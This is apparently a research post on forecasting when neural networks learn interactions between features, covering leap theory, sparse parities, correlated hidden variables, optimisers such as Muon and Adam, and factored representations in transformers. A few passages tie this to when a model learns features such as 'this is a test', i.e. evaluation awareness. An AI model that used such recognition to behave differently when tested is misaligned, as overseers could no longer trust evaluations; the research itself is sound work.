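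Online SGD adds a further cost. Each example also pushes the weights in random directions, and these pushes accumulate, so a weaker signal requires smaller steps. The largest usable step size is about 1/d for k = 1 or 2, and about d^(−k/2) for larger k. With every constant set to one, d = 100 gives:

| Inputs in the product, k | Growth time from 0.1 to 1 | Step size | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
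| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.01 | 230 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.001 | 9,000 |
| 4 | 49.5 | 0.0001 | 495,000 |

The network learns x₁x₂x₃ faster when the target also contains x₁ and x₁x₂. When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the gradient for the weight on x₃ starts at about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With the two extra terms, the network quickly learns the weight on x₁, which makes the gradient for x₂ large. Learning x₂ then raises the gradient for x₃ to about 1, a hundred times its starting value. Abbe and colleagues call targets whose terms add one feature at a time staircases. A partial staircase also helps, since adding x₁x₂ to x₁x₂x₃x₄ lowers the conjectured number of steps from d³ to d.

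Simpler terms in the target help only a network that changes its internal features. A kernel method, which fits a weighted sum of features fixed in advance, needs at least d^D examples to learn a target whose largest product has D inputs, whether or not the target also contains simpler terms.

Abbe and colleagues proved a restricted version of the conjecture. Their theorems cover two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, trained one layer at a time, with a cap on how large the weights can grow. For several products, the main proof requires each to contain the previous one, with a leap of at least 2 between them. It gives the right total time, which the largest leap determines, but not the right time for each smaller leap. Abbe and colleagues got those times only by varying the step size and assuming that the leaps increase during training. This limitation is significant because a forecaster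 needs the time of each leap.

In a simulation at d = 100, both layers were trained together on a sum of four products that introduced 1, 4, 4 and 5 new inputs. The loss fell in four drops, which took roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. These times match the conjecture, but a run at a single value of d cannot show how they change with d.

The leap also measures only the difficulty of finding the relevant inputs, not of combining them. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a target that contains every relevant input separately, plus a product of many of them. Its leap is 1 because the network can find each input from its separate term, but the network still has to fit the large product, which may be hard. If a network already represents A and B, the leap to their product is zero, and the theory gives no estimate of how long the product will take to learn.

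### Slow progress under a flat loss

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on sparse parities, where the label is the product of k out of n random bits, each +1 or −1. This target has no simpler terms, so a guess that identifies all but one of the k bits is no more correlated with the label than one that identifies none. The loss may therefore show little about how close a network is to finding all k.

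Fifteen kinds of network learned parities of 2, 3 and 4 bits from inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits within 100,000 steps. Each needed a suitable learning rate, and some random starts failed. In most of them, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell abruptly. Barak and colleagues studied an idealised network that multiplies k linear functions of an n-bit input. They proved that when k is at least 3 and n is large, the error stays at or above 49% for almost all of the time before convergence.

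The experiments give fairly convincing evidence that SGD doesn't find the right bits by wandering at random, which would make the onset impossible to forecast. In a million runs, none succeeded unusually early, as a random search sometimes would. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and very little on which examples the network saw. Widening the network also stopped speeding up learning beyond a certain width, whereas a random search should keep getting faster.

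This happens because the gradient is already larger for the relevant bits at the start of training. For a single ReLU neuron with 101 inputs, every weight equal to 1, and the label x₁x₂, the average gradient is about 0.04 for the weights on x₁ and x₂ and about 0.0004 for each of the others. Gradient descent therefore initially changes the relevant weights 99 times as fast, long before the network can predict anything. For a product of k bits among n inputs, the difference between the two gradients shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it above the noise takes about n^(k−1) examples, which agrees with the leap estimate.

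Barak and colleagues detected progress by measuring how far the most-changed weight had moved since the start of training. This distance rose gradually while the loss was flat, so it could be used to monitor progress. Predicting learning times from smaller problems worked less well. The number of steps followed a power of n on small problems, but the exponent increased for larger n, so extrapolating from small problems would have predicted learning too early.

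### Training methods with a different exponent

The leap applies to training with squared error on fresh examples, and other training methods can be much faster. In *The Generative Leap*, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) studied what an algorithm can achieve if it can transform the label first. For example, the earlier target y = x³ − 3x is uncorrelated with x, but its sign has a correlation of about −0.44 with x. An algorithm that keeps only the sign can find the right direction from about d examples (100 when d = 100), whereas the leap of 3 implies d² steps (10,000).

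Damian and colleagues defined the generative leap, k*, by allowing any such transformation at each stage. It is never larger than the ordinary leap. For Gaussian inputs, they constructed a method that needs about d^(k*/2) examples, or d if that is larger, and proved that a broad class of efficient algorithms cannot do better. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) notes that almost all common targets of this kind have a generative leap of at most 2, so about d examples are enough.

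Ordinary training can gain some of this advantage. Damian and colleagues cite proofs that SGD does so for single-direction targets when it reuses examples, and that changing the loss function can have a similar effect. Parities of random bits don't benefit, because any function of a label that is always +1 or −1 is a linear function of that label. Language models train with cross-entropy and reuse some text, so the ordinary leap may overstate how quickly their learning times grow with d.

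### Correlated hidden variables

The inputs so far have been independent, but real features are usually correlated, and this can remove most of the delay. In *Sliding Down the Stairs*, Bardone and Goldt (2024) trained networks to distinguish pure noise from data with two special directions, u and v. A Gaussian hidden variable increases the variance along u, so pairwise correlations reveal this direction. A second hidden variable, always +1 or −1, determines the position along v. Bardone and Goldt rescaled the data to make the variance along v match that of the noise, so only correlations among four or more inputs reveal v.

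When the two hidden variables are independent, a single neuron needs about d log² d examples to find u but at least d³ to find v, if the learning rate is small. When they are positively correlated, about d log² d examples are enough for both. The correlation can be weak, as long as it does not shrink as d grows.

The equations for the early part of training show why. Let a and b be the neuron's overlaps with u and v. Without the correlation, b grows at a rate proportional to b³. The correlation adds a term proportional to a. Both overlaps start at about 1/√d, which is 0.088 for d = 128. Ignoring coefficients, the new term is then about 0.088 and the old one about 0.0007, so the correlation makes b grow more than a hundred times faster at the start.

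In simulations at d = 128, a two-layer network began to use the higher-order structure after more than a million steps when the hidden variables were independent, and after more than 10,000 when they were correlated. The speedup required correlation between the hidden variables; making the directions u and v overlap did not help.

For a single neuron, the proof requires the two initial overlaps to have the same sign, which happens in half of all runs. In the other half, the correlation may push both overlaps towards zero. The wide networks in the simulations didn't have this problem, probably because some of their neurons start with overlaps of the same sign.

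*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) extends the result to image generators that learn by removing noise. Its simplified denoiser needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d to learn pairwise structure and at least d³ to learn fourth-order structure. If the hidden variables are correlated, fourth-order structure again takes only about d. The paper also reports training a full-sized denoiser on CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 steps, it did equally well on real images and on Gaussian noise with the same mean and pairwise correlations. After that it did better on the real images, so it had begun to use higher-order structure.

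The simplified denoiser learned when Bardone and colleagues kept the length of its weight vector fixed. Without that constraint, it could stay near its starting point and learn nothing. The time needed to learn therefore depends on both the data and the training method, including details as minor as this one.

These results are encouraging for features such as "the speaker is an AI" and "this is a test", which probably occur together more often than chance. But they concern correlation across the whole dataset, which dependent factors may not have. In the example of two factors and one noisy token, A and B are independent across the dataset and become correlated only in the observer's belief, so this speed-up may not occur. The direction v is also a single feature with a complicated distribution, not an interaction between u and something else.

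Correlation between hidden variables may also remove the sudden onset of learning. Bardone and Goldt found long plateaus in their network's loss when the hidden variables were independent, but a smooth decline when the variables were correlated. The loss also fell smoothly when they trained the same network on CIFAR-10. Natural data may often behave this way. If so, a forecast should predict when a measure will cross its threshold rather than when the loss will drop.

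### Interactions among tokens

Language models also learn simpler interactions first. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) measured this by making "clones" of a text collection that keep interactions among only a limited number of tokens. They trained transformers whose attention weights do not depend on the input and whose only nonlinearity between layers is squaring, then sampled text from each one to form a clone. Such a model with n layers can capture interactions among at most 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens, so 2, 4 and 6 layers give limits of 3, 9 and 33.

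They then trained a standard four-layer transformer to fill in missing words in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and tested it on the clones. Its loss was nearly the same on all the clones until about step 6,000, which suggests that it was using only low-order interactions up to that point. The loss changed little after step 10,000 on the 3-token clone, levelled off at about step 30,000 on the 9-token clone, and was still falling at step 100,000 on the 33-token clone.

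A small GPT-style model, trained to predict the next token, learned in the same order. Its loss on the low-order clones levelled off within 500 steps, while its loss on the others kept falling throughout training. Its overall loss fell smoothly, with no sign of separate stages.

The stages were distinct in a synthetic version where the data contained interactions among exactly four tokens. The loss of a three-layer model paused at the lowest value possible with two-token interactions, and again at the lowest possible with three-token interactions. The last layer's weights changed first, then the middle layer's, then the first layer's. Rende and colleagues explain the beginning of this sequence with the training equations, which show that if all the weights start at zero, the earlier layer cannot change until the later one has.

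This is good evidence that the order of learning extends to language, although the sampling method may have left some unintended correlations in the clones. Rende and colleagues acknowledge that it provides no formula for the learning times. It also measures the size of an interaction in tokens rather than hidden factors. A model may need dozens of tokens to tell who is speaking, so an interaction between the speaker and the setting could involve a great many tokens, or very few if a single phrase reveals both.

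### Composed concepts in image generators

A network may also have to combine features it knows in a way it has never seen. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator on four of the eight combinations of shape, colour and size, then tested it on the other four. The generator could produce the combinations that differed from the nearest training combination by one attribute after about 20 passes through the data. The one that differed by two attributes, a small blue triangle, took about 40 passes.

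The last of these abilities appeared suddenly, partly because of how it was scored. Okawa and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were each correct. The product stayed low until the generator learned to change the colour, which it did late. The average of the three probabilities rose smoothly over the same period.

Suppose a network learns each of n abilities independently, with probability p at every step, and never forgets one. The chance that it has all of them by step t is (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. If p is 0.01, that chance reaches 90% at step 230 for one ability, 296 for two, 335 for three and 454 for ten. The wait for all the abilities grows only with the logarithm of their number, whereas the wait for a parity is multiplied by about d for every extra input beyond the second.

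The two cases differ so much because the formula contains no interaction. Once the network has the separate abilities, it has nothing more to learn. The sudden appearance of a composed ability is therefore weak evidence of a joint representation, since a network with a factored representation could show the same curve.

Park and colleagues studied how the speed of learning a concept depends on its concept signal, which they define as how much the image changes when the concept changes. The generator learned colour faster when the two colours contrasted more, and size faster when the two sizes were further apart. When one signal was much stronger than the other, the generator at first produced images close to a training example when asked for the unseen combination, and learned to combine the concepts later.

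In these experiments, correlation between concepts slowed learning. Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from some of the descriptions of red triangles, so that "triangle" alone came to imply red. The more often they did this, the longer the generator took to produce a blue triangle, and when they removed the word every time, it produced a red triangle when asked for a blue one. This is compatible with Bardone and Goldt's result, because their network had to find a hidden direction and could use a correlated one to find it. The image generator had to separate two concepts, which the correlation made harder. A model that has learned "automated evaluation" as one concept might likewise be slow to recognise a test run by a human.

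Some combinations never appear in a model's output. Okawa and colleagues trained an image generator on data in which small size and triangular shape were hard to tell apart, and it drew small triangles when asked for circles. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix this, and in some cases the generator lost what it had learned.

### What a forecast would need

To predict when a network will learn a real interaction, a forecaster would first want to know how many new features it still has to find, which can be estimated during training. If a probe can already recover A from the activations but not B, one feature is missing, and the wait should be much shorter than if A, B and a third feature were all missing. However, probes can fail, and a network may represent A in a form that is of little use for combining it with B.

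If people or a program can label a sample of texts, one can also estimate the strength of the interaction. To do this, one compares how well the next token can be predicted with and without the correlation between A and B, then multiplies the difference by the share of texts where the correlation matters. An interaction that affects one text in a thousand contributes a thousandth as much to the average gradient as it would if it affected every text. The same sample can be used to measure how strongly A and B are correlated, and to check whether either feature helps prediction alone and so could serve as a step towards learning the combination.

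The value of d is much harder to determine. In the theory, d is the number of inputs the network searches among. In a language model, it might be the number of tokens in the context, the size of the vocabulary, or the number of features that earlier layers already represent. If the estimate of d is ten times too high, the predicted number of steps for a leap of 3 is a hundred times too high.

The exponent and the constant are also uncertain, because they depend on the loss function, the optimiser and how often examples repeat. No existing theory derives them for a transformer that learns an interaction between hidden factors. The practical alternative is to measure the onset in several smaller runs and extrapolate. The extrapolation needs wide error margins because the exponent for parities changed as the problem grew.

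## Checking whether a training run learns in steps

The learning times calculated so far assume plain gradient descent from very small weights, but large language models train differently. Before using one of these times, a forecaster needs to know which of its assumptions hold in the run and what goes wrong when one fails.

| Assumption | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|
| Starting weights are small | The network learns strong and weak directions at about the same time |
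| Strengths are well separated | Neighbouring steps merge |
| The learning rate is small, on a known schedule | Steps come later than calculated, or training diverges |
| The forecaster knows how many layers start small | The time can be wrong by a factor of ten or more |
| No normalisation layer rescales the activations | Smaller starting weights may no longer mean a longer wait |
| The optimiser is plain gradient descent | The order may change, or the steps may disappear |

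Gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss, as Rhee, Simon and Karkada note in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (2026). For a mode of strength s in a linear network, that limit is 1/s. With a learning rate of half the limit, a tiny mode grows by a factor of 2.25 per step instead of the 2.72 used in the formula, so the wait is 23% longer than calculated.

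With a very small learning rate, the run may end before the network leaves the saddle. In *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) took an image network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. With a small learning rate, SGD reached 19% accuracy and Adam reached 95%. SGD reached 94% with a larger, tuned rate. The low accuracy alone doesn't show that SGD was near a saddle, because the steps could have been too short to make much progress. But the loss around the network trained with SGD at the small rate still curved downwards in some directions, as it does near a saddle, and this downward curvature was smaller after training with Adam.

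Normalisation layers divide a list of activations by its overall size. If one comes directly after a weight matrix, making all the matrix's weights ten times smaller leaves the output unchanged and makes their gradient ten times larger. Small weights then grow quickly instead of staying small through a plateau. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large open-weight models, describes such a layer directly after the matrix that produces the attention queries. Other matrices in a transformer have no normalisation directly after them, so the assumption that small weights lead to a plateau can hold in one part of a model and fail in another.

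### Small and large starting weights

The two-weight network can also illustrate training from large weights. Suppose a starts at 10 and b at 0. Their product u approaches s at a rate of a² + b², which is about 100, so it is halfway there after 0.007τ whether s is 1 or 0.1. By the end, for s = 1, b has moved from 0 to 0.1 and a from 10 to 10.0005. The network has fitted the data by adjusting its output weight b, and the feature it computes from the input, which depends on a, has barely changed. Theorists call this lazy learning, and it has no steps because no direction has to grow from almost nothing.

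Between these extremes the change is gradual. When Zhang and colleagues made the random starting weights larger, the plateaus became shorter and less distinct, but at intermediate sizes the networks still learned solutions roughly in order from simpler to more complex.

The rank of the starting weights matters as well as their size. Zhang and colleagues also started linear networks from large weights of low rank. The loss fell exponentially at first and then went through plateaus. When the starting rank was exactly what the task required, the loss fell exponentially with no plateaus, although the network still ended with the low-rank weights typical of feature learning. An exponential loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a network is lazy. Running the same texts through the network at the start and later in training, and checking whether the similarities between their activations have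 changed, gives better evidence.

### Muon and the order of learning

Muon is an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. It averages the gradient for a weight matrix with recent gradients, then sets all non-zero singular values of the result to one. The matrix then moves equally far in every direction the averaged gradient contains, whereas plain gradient descent moves it furthest in the direction where the gradient is strongest.

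*To Use or not to Use Muon*, by Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, analyses a simplified Muon that omits the averaging. In a linear network, gradient descent learns a component of strength s in a time proportional to 1/s, whereas simplified Muon learns all components at the same speed. The two weights for each component grow at a constant rate, so their product is t² until it reaches s at time √s. Weaker components therefore finish first.

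The table compares the two optimisers on the three modes used earlier, with u₀ at 0.0001 for gradient descent and close to zero for Muon. Times are in units of one over the learning rate. Since the two optimisers need different learning rates, only the order within each column is meaningful.

| Strength s | Gradient descent: half of final strength | Gradient descent: strength of 0.05 | Simplified Muon: half of final strength | Simplified Muon: strength of 0.05 |
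|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Under simplified Muon, the order depends on whether onset means reaching half of the final strength or a fixed strength of 0.05. The weakest mode comes first by the half-strength definition, and all three arrive together by the fixed one. Under gradient descent, the strongest mode comes first by either definition. Suppose the first two modes represent A and B separately, the third and weakest represents their interaction, and the input already contains that interaction as a direction. A forecaster who assumes gradient descent would expect the interaction long after A and B, but under Muon it could reach half of its final strength before either of them on the same data. The order under Muon is unknown for an interaction that the network has to build out of A and B, which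 this result does not cover.

Rhee and colleagues reached the same conclusion about order in a separate analysis. They also found that Muon's weights never settle at a fixed learning rate. Each step has a fixed length, so a weight that reaches its target overshoots and oscillates around it until the learning rate falls. Dragutinović and colleagues observed Muon turning slight noise in an already learned direction into a full-sized step. A measure of joint representation could therefore cross its threshold several times, and an increase in rank could partly reflect noise.

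Stronger directions can also finish first under Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues analysed linear attention on a regression task, where each attention head learns one direction of the input. Gradient descent learned the heads one at a time, after a plateau proportional to 1/(λ²ε), where λ is the variance of the input in that direction and ε is the starting size. Simplified Muon learned all the heads together, and with a long context each finished at a time proportional to λ^(−1/3). A direction with eight times the variance therefore takes half as long, so high-variance directions finish first under both optimisers. The number of active heads does not reliably indicate how many the task needs. On a task that needed two heads out of 20, gradient descent activated two and simplified Muon activated all of them.

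### What changed in the Muon experiments

Dragutinović and colleagues then tested whether the choice of optimiser affects what nonlinear networks learn. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, whose position indicated the digit, and trained a small convolutional network with full Muon or with SGD. They then tested the networks on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. The SGD network mostly classified these images by the handwriting, and the Muon network mostly by the pixel. Throughout training, a simple classifier could read both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so both networks represented both features but relied on different ones. Making the pixel brighter removed and then reversed SGD's advantage in classifying by the handwriting.

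A second experiment used a linear network with seven input sources, seven output domains and a shared hidden layer. The task was to map the numbers 1 to 4 to fixed output vectors, but each source encoded the numbers differently. Training covered 14 of the 49 source–output pairs. With SGD, the network also gave the right answers for the 35 unseen pairs, and its hidden layer had a rank of about four, matching the dimension of the task. With simplified Muon, it fitted the training pairs equally well but failed on the others, and the effective rank of its hidden layer was much higher. Gradient descent favours the shared solution, which grows fastest because every training pair contributes to its gradient. Muon removes that advantage by making all directions grow equally fast.

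Rank is an unreliable way to detect joint representation. The Muon network used more directions because it had memorised separate mappings, even though the task had a simple shared structure.

In the third experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with standard attention to count around a cycle of eight numbers in jumps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested it on jumps of −2. The transformer trained with SGD did almost as well on −2 as on 2, while the one trained with Muon did badly. The SGD transformer relied more on one head, while the Muon transformer used both heads about equally. But SGD's advantage disappeared when they added normalisation, added the fully connected layers that ordinary transformers have, or replaced squared error with cross-entropy loss. The result is therefore weak evidence about language models, which use all three. Every experiment in the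 paper was also small enough to finish within minutes on a single processor.

### Which large models use Muon

Several recent large models use Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* reports using it for most of the model and AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, for the token embeddings, the final prediction layer, the normalisation weights and a few smaller parts. Its developers computed each Muon update in ten rounds, the last two of which bring the singular values very close to one, so the simplified theory is realistic in this respect. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes training a 400-billion-parameter model with Muon on 17 trillion tokens. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes experiments with Muon on models of up to 72 billion parameters.

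No single learning-time formula can describe a model like DeepSeek-V4, because its embeddings and attention matrices are trained with different update rules. How a developer groups the weights also matters. Dragutinović and colleagues note that the developers of another large model, GLM-5, got better results by applying Muon to each attention head separately, which equalises directions within a head but not across heads. They mention only speculation that companies use Muon for closed models.

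### Adam

Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of that gradient. Theorists often replace Adam with sign descent, which uses only the gradient's sign and moves every weight by the same amount. In a linear network with diagonal weights, sign descent behaves exactly like simplified Muon, so it doesn't stall at saddles. Depth also doesn't affect how quickly the weights grow. If several layers start at 0.01, sign descent brings them to 0.1 in 0.09 units of time regardless of the number of layers, whereas under gradient descent each extra layer makes this take much longer.

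Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, give evidence that Adam learns more complex features than SGD. In their main example, one class of points forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. A point's height is uncorrelated with its class but helps predict it when combined with the horizontal position. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent uses only the horizontal position, while one trained by sign descent uses both. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss. In experiments with Adam itself and limited data, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

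In another experiment, closer to the problem of interactions, Vasudeva and colleagues used a label that depended on a staircase of products of up to eight inputs. One other input agreed with the label most of the time. They compared networks trained with Adam and SGD at the lowest training loss that both reached, and retrained the last layer to measure what each network had learned. The retrained layer's output had a correlation with the staircase of 0.87 for Adam and 0.51 for SGD. Its correlation with the single misleading input was 0.36 for Adam and 0.78 for SGD. Two networks with the same loss can therefore differ greatly in how much they have learned about combinations of inputs.

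These results seem to conflict with the bright-pixel experiment, in which Adam also relied on the handwriting less than SGD did. Dragutinović and colleagues explain the difference by the strength of the misleading feature. SGD concentrates on the strongest feature, so it relies on the handwriting more than Adam does unless the pixel is stronger. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) is more favourable to Muon, but it compares Muon mainly with Adam, which also lacks SGD's simplicity bias.

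The theory of sign descent leaves out the noise in each batch's gradient. With this noise, Adam probably behaves like something between sign descent and gradient descent, because it divides the gradient by a typical size that includes the noise. If the true gradient g is a tenth of the noise, the weight moves at about a tenth of full speed. For weak signals, speed is therefore proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent, so a rare interaction may still be learned later than common ones.

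Adam's effect on rank is also hard to predict, because Adam rescales individual weights, not directions. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that AdamW greatly reduced the stable rank of a small language model, while Muon preserved it. In a small vision transformer, AdamW did not reduce the rank and performed better than Muon. A pattern of rank growth seen in image models may therefore not hold in language models, even with the same optimiser.

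### How many steps make a smooth loss

The total loss adds up the model's remaining errors on many things it has to learn. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) writes the loss for a memory task as a sum with one term for each question. If the terms drop suddenly but at different times, their sum can still decline smoothly.

The steps blur quickly in a linear network with modes of strength 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, each starting at 0.00000001. As before, there is a clear plateau between the first two modes, but the rises begin to overlap at about the fourth. The tenth and eleventh modes reach half strength at 80.6τ and 88.1τ, only 7.5τ apart, but each takes more than 20τ to rise from 10% to 90%. By then, about three modes are rising at any time and the loss has no visible steps, although the network still learns the modes strictly in order of strength.

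A smooth loss therefore doesn't show whether a network learns in steps. Lazy learning and Muon also produce smooth losses, for different reasons. A sudden drop doesn't prove that a network has left a saddle either, because engineers change training conditions during a run. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* marks a large increase in batch size and several changes in the data mixture on its loss graph, any of which could have changed the shape of the curve.

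*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) also gives a good reason to measure layers separately. The study used saved checkpoints of Pythia, a set of openly released language models, to test how well recent weight changes predicted the next ones. Predictability changed at different times in attention and fully connected layers, and no single event in the loss curve accounted for these changes. Most large weight matrices were unpredictable as a whole but contained small groups of more predictable weights, which shifted during training. The checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart, so the results neither support nor rule out brief steps in learning.

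### A diagnostic procedure

A forecaster with access to checkpoints and a smaller copy of the model can check the assumptions in this order:

1. Write down which optimiser trains each group of weights, the learning-rate schedule, and the dates of any changes in batch size or data. Do not count a drop in loss at one of those dates as a step.
2. Run a fixed set of texts through the model at the start and at later checkpoints. If the similarities between their activations barely change while the loss falls, the network is lazy and the stepwise formulas do not apply.
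3. In the smaller copy, pick some directions that the network has learned and trace their strength back to the start. Under gradient descent in the two-layer linear case, early growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Under simplified Muon, the square root of the strength is a straight line on an ordinary scale.
4. Compare the gaps between onsets with the time each direction takes to rise. If the rises are longer than the gaps, forecast when a specific measure will cross its threshold, and ignore the shape of the total loss.
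5. Train the smaller copy again from weights ten times smaller. In the two-layer linear case, gradient descent should learn a direction of strength s about 2.3τ/s later, which is 23τ for s = 0.1. If there is no such delay, discard the calculated times and measure onsets in several small runs that use the same optimiser and starting scale as the full model.

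## What transformers do when factors depend on one another

The five-factor experiments of Shai and colleagues come closest to showing a network move from a factored representation towards a joint one during training. The data are synthetic, so one can calculate the correct belief after any sequence, and a single setting controls how strongly the factors depend on each other. These experiments should therefore have offered the best chance to forecast when such a change would happen.

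### Five factors in one token

Each of the five factors emits a symbol at every position. Three are copies of Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols, and two are copies of Bloch Walk, which has four symbols. No finite set of hidden states can generate Bloch Walk exactly, but a belief about it takes only two dimensions, as for Mess3. The five symbols can combine in 3³ × 4² = 432 ways, and each combination is one token. A start token brings the vocabulary to 433. Nothing about a token shows that it stands for five symbols, so the network can discover the factors only by learning which tokens tend to follow others.

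The main network was a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of width 120. Shai and colleagues trained it with Adam on sequences of eight tokens, 25,000 sequences at a time, and used three versions of the process:

| Version | What links the factors | What a factored representation loses | Effective dimension after the early collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nothing | Nothing | 11 |
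| Chain | Symbols from earlier factors change how later factors behave | Nothing | 10 |
| Noisy tokens | A random token sometimes replaces the true one | Correlations between factors | About 10, then higher if there is enough noise |

### Collapse when factoring costs nothing

With independent factors, the untrained network's activations had an effective dimension of about 100. Early in training it fell below 10, then rose slightly and settled at 11. A perfect factored representation would have an effective dimension of 10, and a perfect joint representation would have one of 135. The joint belief varies in 242 dimensions, but 135 of them hold 95% of the variance. The loss fell along with the dimension for about the first 1,000 steps, then kept falling slowly while the dimension hardly changed. A linear regression could recover the belief about each of the five factors from the activations.

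Activations can have a low dimension even if each factor lacks its own subspace. To test for separate subspaces, Shai and colleagues varied each of the five factors' symbols in turn, held the other four fixed, and found the directions in which the activations moved. The dimensions for the five factors added up to 14, compared with 12 for all of them together, so the subspaces overlapped only slightly. Before training, each factor alone had spread over about as many dimensions as all five together. Only the two leading directions for each factor became nearly orthogonal to those of the others, and representing a belief about one factor takes two dimensions.

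The transformer begins separating the factors before its first layer. After training, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors had about 12 non-negligible singular values. Recording the five symbols separately takes 12 dimensions, two for each three-symbol factor and three for each four-symbol factor.

The chain gave almost the same result as the independent version, as the theory predicts for factors that influence one another but stay conditionally independent.

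Networks factored at width 120, where the stream has no room for 135 dimensions, but also at widths up to 480, so a lack of room is not necessary for factoring. Networks trained on sequences of 33 and 101 tokens also factored. These checks do not show how width or context length affects when a later expansion occurs.

Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a running state, factored less sharply than transformers. A simple recurrent network of width 32 needed 10 dimensions to capture about 95% of the variance, but one of width 64 needed about 16. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers, had a similarly wide spread at width 32. Even a simple recurrent network of width 256, wide enough to represent the joint belief, ended up much closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

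### How noise ties the factors together

The third version uses the noisy channel from the two-factor example. With probability ε, a random token replaces the true one, which leaves the beliefs about all five factors correlated. If a genuine token would shift the probability of some state of factor m by Δₘ and of some state of factor n by Δₙ, the covariance between them after that token is

ε(1 − ε)ΔₘΔₙ.

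Each further token may also be genuine or random, so after eight tokens the belief is a weighted average over up to 256 patterns of genuine and random tokens.

Shai and colleagues trained networks at noise levels ε = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. At every level, the effective dimension first fell to about 10 within hundreds of steps. For ε up to 0.05, the final variance was spread across dimensions almost as it was without noise. At ε = 0.1 and above, the networks later used more dimensions, and the number increased with the noise. Even at 0.5, the final spread looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

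The expansion probably comes partly from the network learning the correlations, but the evidence is the spread of variance, which cannot show what the new dimensions contain. Noise also weakens what each token reveals, which could make the learned directions smaller relative to the remaining random variation. A regression that recovers the covariances themselves would settle whether the network has learned the correlations. The main network also has only 120 dimensions, so it could not reach the joint prediction of 135.

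### A preference for factors, or the larger gain first

The February 2026 preprint treats the early collapse as evidence of an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to factor even when this reduces accuracy. It describes the factored solution as a "representational attractor" that the network leaves only under sustained pressure from the loss. In one abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Shai and colleagues drop this claim and write only that models "gradually expand their effective dimensionality" when noise or dependencies break the factored structure. The evidence supports this new wording better, but it may not be a retraction, since a second page on the conference's site still carries the preprint's abstract.

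The sizes of the gains could explain why the separate beliefs come first, without any preference for them. At ε = 0.2, the published parameters imply that an observer who ignored the first token of a sequence would predict the second with a loss of ln 432, or about 6.07 nats. Keeping a separate belief about each factor lowers this by about 0.036 nats, and adding the correct correlations lowers it by only about another 0.0001 nats. Shai and colleagues call the information lost at high noise substantial, so correlations presumably matter more for later tokens. But if the gap is still anywhere near this large, any method that first learns the directions that reduce the loss most will begin with the separate beliefs.

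To show a real preference for factoring, one would need to train the network on a process where the correlations improve prediction as much as the separate beliefs do, and see which it learns first.

### Why the collapse is hard to forecast from

In the theory of stepwise learning, a network starts from almost nothing and adds directions, whereas in these experiments the effective dimension starts at about 100 and falls. The two can be compatible because effective dimension depends only on the relative sizes of the directions. If 10 of the 120 directions carry learned beliefs and the other 110 carry random variation of variance 1, the effective dimension falls to 10 once each learned direction has a variance of about 209, or a standard deviation about 14 times that of a random direction. This can happen without any random direction shrinking. Starting with smaller weights would not remove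 the fall, since scaling all the activations down leaves the effective dimension unchanged.

The brief dip below 10 may be a sign of stepwise learning, since it would occur if a few learned directions outgrew the others before they caught up. Confirming this would require tracking each direction separately, because the number of directions alone does not show which ones grew or when.

Shai and colleagues give no law for the later expansion. They suggest that a network has to add dimensions to get below a critical loss that depends on ε, but they do not calculate that loss or the time needed to reach it. They also describe the expansion as slow, so its measured timing depends on the threshold one chooses.

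The measured onset of a feature can depend strongly on the error threshold used to define it. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) trained 16 small transformers on a single Mess3 process for 10 million steps each, and measured throughout training how well a linear readout recovered the correct belief. After an early phase, the error fell smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of steps. If the error falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, for example, then halving the threshold means the onset takes four times as many steps.

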